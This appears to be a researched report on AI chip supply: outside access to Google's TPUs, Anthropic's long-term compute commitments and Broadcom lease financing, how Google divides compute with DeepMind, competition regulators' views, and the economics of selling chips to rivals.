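Companies that can't build a good AI chip of their own can use Google's. For more than seven years they could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud, but since late 2025 Google and Broadcom have also agreed to supply them for other companies' data centers. Anthropic, the customer whose terms are best known, has committed about $282 billion to Google Cloud and to TPU leases through Broadcom. It gets cheap computing during a shortage, but it must keep paying for years whether or not it needs the chips, and Google also sells a rival model.

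### How access widened

Early customers used TPUs only where Google had installed them, which was enough for some large projects. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained the larger of its Apple Intelligence models on 8,192 v4 chips in Google's cloud, and the smaller one, which runs on its phones, on 2,048 v5p chips.

Anthropic had been a Google Cloud customer since 2023. In October 2025 the two companies announced a much larger agreement for up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Broadcom is expected to sell some of those chips directly to Anthropic, which would leave about 600,000 for Anthropic to rent from Google. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.60 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $42 billion over five years.

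In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the next agreement, with Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027. Broadcom told investors the amount was about 3.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. This is on top of the gigawatt due in 2026. If the new chips need about as much power as Ironwood, 3.5 gigawatts would run roughly three million of them.

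Other companies have moved more slowly. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was discussing renting TPUs from Google Cloud in 2026 and putting billions of dollars' worth in its own data centres from 2027. Meta has since started renting them. Oracle plans to offer TPUs from 2027, which would let developers rent Google's chips from a cloud company that has no frontier model of its own.

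OpenAI's position is less certain. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the company had begun renting TPUs, and OpenAI replied that it was testing some but had no plans to use them at scale. Later press reports described a plan to buy them, which is much weaker evidence than a signed lease. TPUs could train OpenAI's models, which Jalapeño can't do.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The most detailed evidence on terms comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment raised the minimum Google Cloud commitment from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion and put the company's total commitments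 at $895.4 billion. Nearly all of that total is for compute and infrastructure.

The table shows the main agreements. Its information on the amendment comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and its information on the original prospectus comes from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The figure for the Broadcom leases comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

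| Supplier | Main chips | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion of leases | Five years | No early exit made public |
| Google and others | TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, price and other conditions |
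| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As with Amazon, and for any part Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

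Under its agreements with Google and Amazon, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum, subject to some adjustments. If it used only $80 billion of Google's services by July 2033, for example, it would still owe Google about $41 billion. Sean calculates that the Google minimum averages $16.5 billion a year. At $1.60 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 1.2 million Ironwood chips running all year, though Anthropic will also be paying for newer chips at other prices.

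The amounts in the table can't simply be added up. The SpaceX figure is a ceiling because either company can cancel, and Anthropic leaves the estimate for 2028 to 2031 out of its $895.4 billion total. According to EconoTimes, $213.8 billion of that total comes with cancellation rights or depends on conditions that suppliers or Anthropic must meet first. The remaining commitments, about $682 billion, are harder to get out of.

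Outsiders can see only one side of Anthropic's deal with Google. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 SEC filings. Of 18 relationships, only four are named in both companies' filings, and neither Google's investment nor its cloud contract is among them. The companies also blacked out the price of a pod in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot check SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.60 an hour.

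### How the Broadcom leases work

Anthropic gets TPUs for Anthropic Direct, its programme of leasing chips itself, through the Broadcom leases. An Anthropic subsidiary pays Broadcom rent every quarter. Most of the $161.2 billion appears to come from one five-year lease worth $125.2 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent. Anthropic doesn't receive the loan as cash. Instead, it can give Broadcom a note, a written promise to pay later, in place of a rent payment, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The note carries 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues it while in breach of the agreement. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so after five years $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

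The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the money, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic doesn't expect to issue any notes before it sells shares to the public.

Someone also has to pay for the chips upfront. In at least one case, a separate company bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI explains that a long lease sets how much Anthropic should pay and when, but lenders must still judge whether it will. Broadcom and Google have longer records and more varied income, so lenders accept their promises more readily. Both also profit when more TPUs go into service.

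Broadcom therefore takes on much of the risk that Anthropic won't be able to pay, and Anthropic gets chips on credit that a young company would struggle to get on its own. In exchange, Anthropic has had to put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. If Anthropic defaults, much of the remaining rent can fall due at once, and its right to pay with notes may shrink at the same time.

### Google as supplier, investor, sales channel and rival

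Google is an investor in Anthropic as well as a chip supplier. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 if Anthropic asks for it and meets certain conditions. Google can also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, and any such purchase would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap.

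Google Cloud also sells Claude to its customers and collects a fee from Anthropic. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays such fees to cloud companies on nearly half of its sales. Google's Gemini competes with Claude for many of the same customers.

The investment gives Google little formal control. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. Google's influence comes through supply and money. Part of the $20 billion depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google can delay payment if Anthropic misses them. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has always beaten these targets. But if Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Google's money could be delayed just when Anthropic's fixed payments were hardest to meet.

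According to Forlini, Anthropic also warns investors that its suppliers may learn how its business runs and how much compute it needs, and could use that knowledge to plan competing products. A cloud company can see when a customer suddenly orders more chips, even if it can't read the customer's data. The sealed hardware in Google's new 8tx chip protects a model's weights while the model runs, but it doesn't hide how many chips the customer orders.

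Leasing through Broadcom lets Google see less of Anthropic's daily operations, but Anthropic depends just as much on Google's chip design and adds another powerful supplier. Anthropic warns that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to compute. Broadcom also has good reason to be careful, since KSL reports that Anthropic is likely to be its largest compute customer in 2027.

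### What a buyer gains

The most obvious gain is a lower price. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic pays about 40% less per hour for Ironwood than a large buyer pays for Nvidia's GB300. The fall in Anthropic's costs relative to revenue is not good evidence of that saving. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, but it attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy. That growth would have lowered the share with any chip. The share rose again, to 58%, in the third quarter of 2026.

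Having too little compute on order was expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. It bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year deals. It lost $567 million from operations that quarter, and would have broken even if the short-term compute had cost about 11% less. Long contracts also secure a buyer's place in the queue, which matters because Anthropic has to order compute 12 to 18 months before it gets it, according to Global Data Center Hub.

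A second kind of chip also gives a buyer an alternative if its first supplier is short of chips or expensive. Anthropic now uses TPUs, Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It says it manages them as "a single, fungible pool", using its own software to decide which work runs on which chip. Inference is easier to move between kinds of chip than a big training run, which needs thousands of linked chips of the same kind for weeks.

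Anthropic has probably gained bargaining power as well. In March and April 2026 it signed large agreements with Google, Broadcom and Amazon. Along with these deals, Google and Amazon bought about $15 billion of its shares between them, and the three companies offered up to $77 billion more in later financing. The suppliers may have offered this money because they feared losing Anthropic's business to each other, but they may also have wanted to help a fast-growing customer buy more. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, quoted by KSL, sees Broadcom as following Nvidia, which has used its own wealth to increase chip sales.

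Anthropic's commitments aren't spread evenly across its suppliers, though. The Google Cloud minimum and the Broadcom leases together are more than two and a half times the Amazon minimum, before counting the extra TPU compute for 2028 to 2031. A fault that delayed a TPU generation by six months would delay supply from both Google Cloud and Broadcom. Anthropic has some protection because it tries to secure data centres early and commit to the chips later, so a building can hold whichever chips are ready when it opens.

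### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to buying billions of dollars of compute, but much of its revenue is not guaranteed. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, but it has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year after September.

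The company isn't close to missing a payment. It held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its sales were about $17 billion a quarter. The danger is that demand could fall while compute costs stayed the same. If third-quarter revenue had been a third lower with the same compute bill, compute would have taken 87% of revenue instead of 58%, before paying any staff.

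Prices could cause the same problem. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to charge less for its models. If Google cut Gemini's prices, that could reduce the revenue Anthropic uses to pay Google. It would also lower the value of Google's stake in Anthropic, so Google has some reason not to cut prices.

Anthropic's TPU commitment would cost it more than using GB300s if its use fell below about 59% of the capacity it has promised to pay for. The effective cost of each hour it uses is $1.60 divided by the share of capacity used. At half use, that is $3.20, compared with an estimated $2.71 for an hour on a GB300. The break-even point is lower if the alternative is GPUs at short notice. Anthropic's SpaceX contract works out at about $5.30 an hour, and against that price the commitment pays off as long as Anthropic uses more than about 30% of the capacity.

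These thresholds hold only if prices stay as they are. By 2033 much better chips will exist, and a contract signed in 2026 may look expensive unless Anthropic can spend its committed minimum on newer TPUs at good prices. The SpaceX contracts cost far more per hour, but Anthropic can leave them on 90 days' notice, so it is partly paying for flexibility. Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, long enough to outlast several generations of chips.

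### Moving software from CUDA to TPUs

Most AI developers start with software written for Nvidia GPUs. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming those GPUs, was introduced in 2006 and includes libraries of fast, ready-made routines. Few researchers write CUDA code themselves. They usually write models in PyTorch, a set of Python tools that Meta's researchers created, and PyTorch calls the CUDA routines for them. Google's researchers mostly use a different set of tools, JAX, so the best TPU software was built around it.

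A developer who moves a large model to TPUs has several jobs to do:

- rewrite the model in JAX, or get the PyTorch version running on a TPU
- replace any special routines that engineers wrote by hand for Nvidia chips, such as fast versions of attention
- work out again how to divide the model among chips, since a torus of TPUs moves data differently from a rack of GPUs
- check that the model still learns as well as before, because small differences in arithmetic or settings can change the result

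The work can be small. Kishnani and colleagues spent a week on it, using a few chips. A frontier developer has far more code, and much of its advantage comes from getting extra speed out of each chip.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company needs 50 engineers for a year to switch to TPUs, at $1 million each. By SemiAnalysis's September 2026 estimates, an outside buyer saves about $0.52 an hour by running Ironwood instead of a B200, or about $4,600 a year for each chip. The company would need about 11,000 chips to earn back the $50 million in one year. With 1,000 chips, it would save only enough to pay four or five engineers. Anthropic can spread the cost over a million chips.

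TorchTPU is Google's attempt to make it easier to move PyTorch code from GPUs to TPUs. PyTorch could already run on TPUs, but awkwardly. On a GPU, PyTorch normally carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop and inspect intermediate results. Google's older software collected operations into a batch, compiled them with XLA and only then ran them. As a result, code that worked well on a GPU could be slow or hard to debug on a TPU. For example, changing the input size could force the software to compile the program again.

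Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Google had decided to directly support PyTorch's normal way of working, mainly because Meta was interested in TPUs but didn't want to switch to JAX. Reuters reported the following month that Google was working closely with Meta on the project and considering making parts of the software open source.

If TorchTPU works well, a developer may be able to keep most of its PyTorch code, which would remove much of the first job in the list and some of the fourth. TorchTPU can't rewrite special GPU routines or choose the best way to divide a model across a torus, so companies seeking the highest utilisation would still need specialists. If the team in the example shrank from 50 engineers to 10, the break-even point would fall from about 11,000 chips to about 2,200, a cluster size that many more companies have.

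Better PyTorch support would also make it easier to leave TPUs. A company that rewrites its models in JAX and tunes them for TPUs would have to do similar work to go back to Nvidia, whereas one that keeps its models in PyTorch can compare prices every time it needs more chips.

### What competition authorities have concluded

The staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic and Google with Anthropic. It described deals in which the cloud companies received shares and, in some cases, rights to be consulted, while the AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They raised three concerns:

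- the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get compute and skilled engineers
- AI developers could find it harder to change suppliers
- cloud companies could get sensitive information that others can't see

Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to the second and third concerns in the FTC report. Anthropic's minimum payments make leaving Google expensive until 2033, and the company has warned that suppliers could learn from its orders. But Anthropic signed up with Broadcom, Microsoft and SpaceX after the report, so its partnerships with Google and Amazon didn't stop it from finding other suppliers. It is harder to tell whether smaller developers have lost access to compute, because chips have been scarce for everyone.

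In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation, because it didn't believe Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. The CMA didn't rule on whether Google supplies chips on fair terms.

Google's stake in Anthropic also came up in the US government's case against its search monopoly. In November 2024 the Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its investments in AI companies, and Anthropic objected. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025 and asked instead for notice of future deals.

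In July 2025 the CMA finished a wider investigation of cloud computing. It found that competition wasn't working well and recommended a closer look at Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest suppliers in Britain, but not at Google.

These decisions all predate the October 2025 agreement. When the CMA made its 2024 decision, Google had reportedly invested about $2 billion in Anthropic. Google has since bought $10 billion of shares in a single deal and signed a contract worth at least twelve times that. The new shares have no voting rights, and the 14.99% cap is just under the 15% level at which the CMA says it may examine a minority stake. A merger review that considered only control could therefore reach the same conclusion.

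A foreclosure case would have to examine supply instead. An authority would need to show that Google had held back TPUs or offered worse terms, and that Anthropic couldn't reasonably replace them. Anthropic's other contracts would make the second point hard to prove. It would be easier to prove for a developer that had moved all its software to TPUs and had no other supplier.

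## How much of Google's computing power reaches its own AI lab?

Google DeepMind probably had access to about a third of the AI compute that Google owned at the end of 2025. Google rented some of the rest to cloud customers such as Anthropic and used some for Search, advertising and other products. Nearly a third was not yet running. Google doesn't publish a figure for DeepMind, so these numbers are Epoch AI's estimates, and the one for DeepMind could easily be off by the equivalent of half a million Nvidia H100 chips.

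### What Google owned

Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). TPUs provided about 3.7 million of Google's total, and Nvidia GPUs provided 1.2 million.

Epoch AI estimated these figures from the chip companies' revenue. It assigned every TPU made up to the end of 2025 to Google, because Broadcom had probably delivered few or none to other companies by then. Nvidia says that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its few largest cloud customers, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Analysts' estimates up to the end of 2024 gave Google about 8% of that revenue. Epoch AI had no estimates for 2025, so it raised the share to about 9% for that year to fit Nvidia's statements.

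The count includes chips that Google rents out. Google buys GPUs partly because many cloud customers want them. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI says Google also has to install GPUs because it doesn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres.

### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Chips take weeks or months to install after delivery. Google's stock of compute grew nearly fourfold in 2025, so many of its chips had just arrived at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 69% of Google's compute was running by then, or about 3.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's article in May assumed a shorter delay and estimated about 4 million.

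The next step is to divide the running chips. Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half also runs Gemini, because Google Cloud sells it to businesses, and Epoch AI counts this as DeepMind's compute. It estimates that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which Google uses for its own products and research:

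DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 46%

That comes to about 1.58 million H100e, which is 46% of the capacity that was running and 32% of what Google owned. If the running capacity was instead 4 million H100e, the figure from May, the share would be 40%. The table applies Epoch AI's central estimates to everything Google owned.

| Where Google's compute was at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of what Google owned |
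|---|---|---|
| Not yet running | 1.56 | 31% |
| Google Cloud: chips rented to customers, and other companies' models | 1.11 | 22% |
| Google Cloud: Gemini for businesses | 0.60 | 12% |
| Internal: DeepMind's research and training, and Gemini for consumers | 0.97 | 20% |
| Internal: advertising, recommendations, Search ranking and other products | 0.74 | 15% |

The 35% comes from comparing Google with its rivals. Epoch AI believes Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Anthropic probably used the equivalent of fewer than 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to serve all its customers, so Google probably used less than that to serve Gemini to businesses.

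Anthropic probably accounted for much of the compute that Google Cloud rented out. About half of Anthropic's compute was Amazon's Trainium. The other half, about 650,000 H100e, was TPUs and Nvidia GPUs rented from Google and Amazon, so Google supplied at most about that much.

The 57% is more of a guess. One clue is that Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025, most of which was shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, but DeepMind's chips are cheaper to run, so DeepMind may have had about as much research compute as OpenAI.

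SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's even split. Training would then use 80% of the internal half, leaving only a tenth of Google's compute for Gemini's consumer users, Search, advertising, maps and all other internal uses.

Google's other businesses are a reason to think DeepMind's share is lower. Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, and Epoch AI thinks Meta uses about half of its running compute to recommend posts and advertisements. Considering all of this, Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running compute between a third and two-thirds.

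### Did DeepMind have more compute than OpenAI?

The table shows how much compute the five largest American developers had for research, training and inference. It gives Epoch AI's median estimates, in millions of H100e, and the range that Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
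| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for the power its data centres can supply |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | An estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

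The range for OpenAI is narrower than the one for DeepMind because OpenAI has said its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that into H100e using the power needs of the Nvidia chips OpenAI probably had. It got a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e, from the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

DeepMind's figure is the product of several uncertain numbers, and small changes to them could put it ahead of OpenAI. That would happen if DeepMind's share of Google's running chips were 51% instead of 46%, or if the share were still 46% but Google had 4 million H100e running, which would give DeepMind 1.84 million. If the errors in the DeepMind and OpenAI estimates are unrelated, the ranges imply roughly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute.

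H100e doesn't account for utilisation, which may have differed between the labs because OpenAI mainly used GPUs and DeepMind mainly used TPUs. If SemiAnalysis's figures of 30% for Nvidia's GPUs and 40% for Ironwood held for the two labs, DeepMind could have done about a fifth more useful arithmetic than OpenAI despite having less compute measured in H100e. Nobody has published either lab's utilisation across all its chips.

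Anthropic had about three-quarters as much compute as DeepMind, even though it owned hardly any chips. Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025, while DeepMind's grew less than fourfold. DeepMind's growth rate is doubtful, though, because Epoch AI had no information about how Google divided its chips in 2024 and calls its assumption about the split "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### How the division changed in 2026

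Ashkenazi told investors in February 2026 that "just over half" of Google's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud that year, so the planned split had hardly changed. She didn't say whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed. Google hadn't published a newer figure by late October.

It is unclear whether the split covers TPUs outside Google's data centres. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, published by SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated in August that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 would be sold directly to Anthropic. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents from Google Cloud and the many more that Anthropic and Meta have agreed to rent.

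For 2026 alone, Epoch AI separately estimates that Anthropic would own 10–20% of the TPUs Google produces. It calculates that the gigawatt of TPUs due to Anthropic that year is about 600,000 Ironwood chips, and some analysts expect Google to make more than 4 million TPUs in total. The two estimates cover different periods but are similar in size.

If Anthropic buys 20% of new TPUs and Google divides the rest as it did in 2025, DeepMind will get 46% of the remaining 80%, or about 37% of the total. It will still get more TPUs each year as long as production grows by more than about a quarter. DeepMind's loss also depends on whether Google could have had those chips without Anthropic's orders.

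Google's direct sales of TPU systems were only starting in mid-2026. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google sold about $1.2 billion of them in the second quarter at around $35 billion per gigawatt, which would be about 34 megawatts, or 20,000 Ironwood chips. They expect these sales to reach $120 billion by the end of 2027. Haranas reports that TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth by the third quarter of 2026.

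The GPUs Google rents from SpaceX may free some TPUs for research. Epoch AI presumes they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or 18% of DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025.

Pichai repeated in an October podcast interview that DeepMind's frontier research comes first, and said that Google was giving up short-term revenue as a result. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that he didn't say how much revenue or compute was involved. In August, Kan and colleagues had concluded that Google Cloud had won its fight with the Gemini team over chips.

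Both accounts could be partly right. Pichai said that Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead. DeepMind can have first claim when Google makes those plans and still run short later if its needs grow faster than expected. By then, Google has promised much of the remaining capacity to customers under long contracts. Kan and colleagues contrast this with Meta and SpaceX, which they say rent out spare compute on terms that let the companies take it back for their own researchers.

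### The queue inside Google

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepMind's researchers compete for TPUs with Google Cloud, Search and each other (*Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing*, 2026; republished in full by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," said Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington. Current and former employees said that compute went mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, and that they sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers.

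One of them was Andrew Dai, who noticed in 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell who was winning a board game from photographs of the board, and neither could rival models. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but decided he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left to start a company, Elorian, to work on the problem.

Google used to divide compute differently. Before 2023 it had two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Brain researchers received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, a former researcher, said colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google then merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure, and large language models began to need far more compute than earlier projects.

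Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said that it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. DeepMind's researchers were already competing with Gemini for compute before Anthropic ordered up to a million TPUs in October 2025, so outside sales can't be the only cause of the shortage.

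Most of the researchers named in the story had left Google, and several now run start-ups that need to attract investors and staff, which gives them a reason to describe Google as a frustrating place to work. Google said it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its top priorities. The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* reports that a source gave CNBC a similar account in August, saying that Google divides its capacity years ahead among research, products and cloud customers, but that its priorities can change with little notice.

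Google can also find more compute for people it wants to keep. Goldie said the company offered her more compute when she was about to leave. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million. Ricursive has about as much compute as Google had offered her, but she no longer needs approval from managers many levels above her.

### Why a shortage shows up as experiments not run

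Training the final version of a model uses only part of a lab's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to other work, mainly experiments, and says other labs follow the same pattern.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on pods of 8,960 v5p chips, and each pod has a peak speed of about 4,200 H100e. Even ten of those pods would be about a tenth of the 420,000 H100e that DeepMind probably had at the end of 2024.

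Experiments take so much compute because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Researchers usually have to test an idea at several sizes before they risk it in an expensive run. Suppose a lab does the following:

- It tests 100 ideas, using 1% of the final run's compute for each.
- It tests the best 20 again at 3% each.
- It tests the best five at 10% each.

The three rounds would use 100%, 60% and 50% of the final run's compute, together more than twice as much as the run itself. Demis Hassabis has also said that researchers "need a lot of chips to be able to experiment on new ideas", according to The Next Web.

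Experiments are also the easiest work to postpone. A lab can't stop serving its users, and stopping a big training run halfway would waste the compute already used. A lab with 100 units of compute might use 45 to serve users, 25 for its next model and 30 for experiments. If it lost 10 units and protected the first two uses, it would have to cut the compute for experiments by a third.

A shortage of computing power may not delay the next model, so people outside the lab are unlikely to notice it. It affects later models if one of the experiments that researchers couldn't run would have led to a better one. The shortage also changes which experiments researchers propose. Dai said that people who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at the top labs work on language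 models because they would get no chips for the subjects that really interest them.

Some of this research happens elsewhere. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run. He left in 2024 and co-founded ReflectionAI, which now rents compute from SpaceX. Kan and colleagues say other researchers leave, raise money from investors including Google's venture fund, and spend it on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud.

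## Is it better for the owner to keep its chips or to sell them?

An owner usually does better to sell chips to a rival that could get similar ones elsewhere, because refusing would hurt the rival very little and cost the owner a profit. Keeping them makes more sense in a shortage, when the owner's own lab is waiting for chips. Both conditions applied to Google's sales to Anthropic, since Anthropic had other suppliers and DeepMind's researchers were queuing for TPUs. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly in older industries such as railways, cement and telephones.

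### The argument that refusing to sell gains nothing

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists worried that a company that made both a product and an input its rivals needed would use its control of the input to take over the market for the product. *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) describes how the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers, rejected this view in the 1960s and 1970s. Its members argued that there is only one final product, so there is only one monopoly profit, and a supplier can collect all of it through the price of the input.

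Suppose one company is the only maker of AI chips. Each chip costs it $4 and lets an AI company sell one unit of service. Customers would buy one unit at $99, two at $98 and so on. The largest possible profit from this market is $2,304, from selling 48 units at $52 each. The chipmaker can earn all of that by charging $52 for a chip and letting the AI companies compete until they make no profit. Buying one of the AI companies and shutting out the others would not increase the chipmaker's profit.

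Shutting rivals out could even lose Google money. Rey and Tirole (2006) note in their survey *A Primer on Foreclosure* that rivals may have lower costs or offer customers more variety, and that the supplier can share in the extra profit. For example, if a TPU earns more running Claude than it would running Gemini, Google can charge Anthropic more than the chip is worth to Google's own lab.

### Why refusing can pay after all

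The Chicago argument assumes that the chipmaker can stick to its price. Hart and Tirole's *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990) showed that this is difficult when the chipmaker makes private deals. Suppose the chipmaker charges each of two AI companies $1,248 for 24 chips, which is what each company would earn from them at a price of $52. The chipmaker has a reason to sell 12 more chips secretly to one of the companies. There would be 60 units on the market, the price would fall to $40, and the other company would earn only $960 from chips that cost it $1,248.

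Both companies expect this, so neither agrees to pay $1,248. In Hart and Tirole's model, the chipmaker sells 32 chips to each, the price of the service falls to $36, and the chipmaker earns $2,048, about 11% less than the full monopoly profit of $2,304. If it owned one of the AI companies and sold nothing to the other, it would have no reason to undercut itself and could earn the full monopoly profit.

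The answer changes again if the rival can buy a worse chip elsewhere. Suppose the chipmaker owns the other AI company, and the rival can get other chips for $16 each. If the chipmaker refuses to sell, the rival buys those chips and sells 24 units. The chipmaker's own AI company sells 36, the price is $40, and the chipmaker earns $1,296. If the chipmaker instead supplies the rival's 24 chips at just under $16 each, prices and quantities stay the same, and the chipmaker earns about $288 more. Rey and Tirole conclude that an owner in this position generally wants to sell its rivals a limited amount.

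Anthropic's position looks more like this second case. It also uses Trainium and GPUs, so Google can't keep it out of the market by withholding TPUs.

A supplier can still gain by making a rival's chips more expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company is better off competing against rivals with high costs, even if none of them leaves the market. Predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive rivals out, costs money now for an uncertain reward later. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, because rivals cut their output and the price rises.

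Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals. The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant company's own average cost. If the company keeps its output the same, the price rises by

rise in rivals' cost of an extra unit ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × (1 − s)))

Here s is the dominant company's market share, D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and S is the percentage by which rivals raise their output when the price rises by 1%. With s at one half, D at 1 and S at 2, the price rises by half as much as the rivals' costs. Raising their costs by $2 would then raise the price by $1, so it would be profitable to spend $0.90 a unit to do it.

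By SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates, refusing to rent Anthropic an Ironwood chip would have cost Google $0.32 an hour in profit and cost Anthropic $0.69 an hour, the extra cost of using Nvidia's GB200 instead. Refusing would hurt Anthropic more than Google, but OpenAI and others would collect much of the benefit because Google is not the dominant seller of AI models to businesses.

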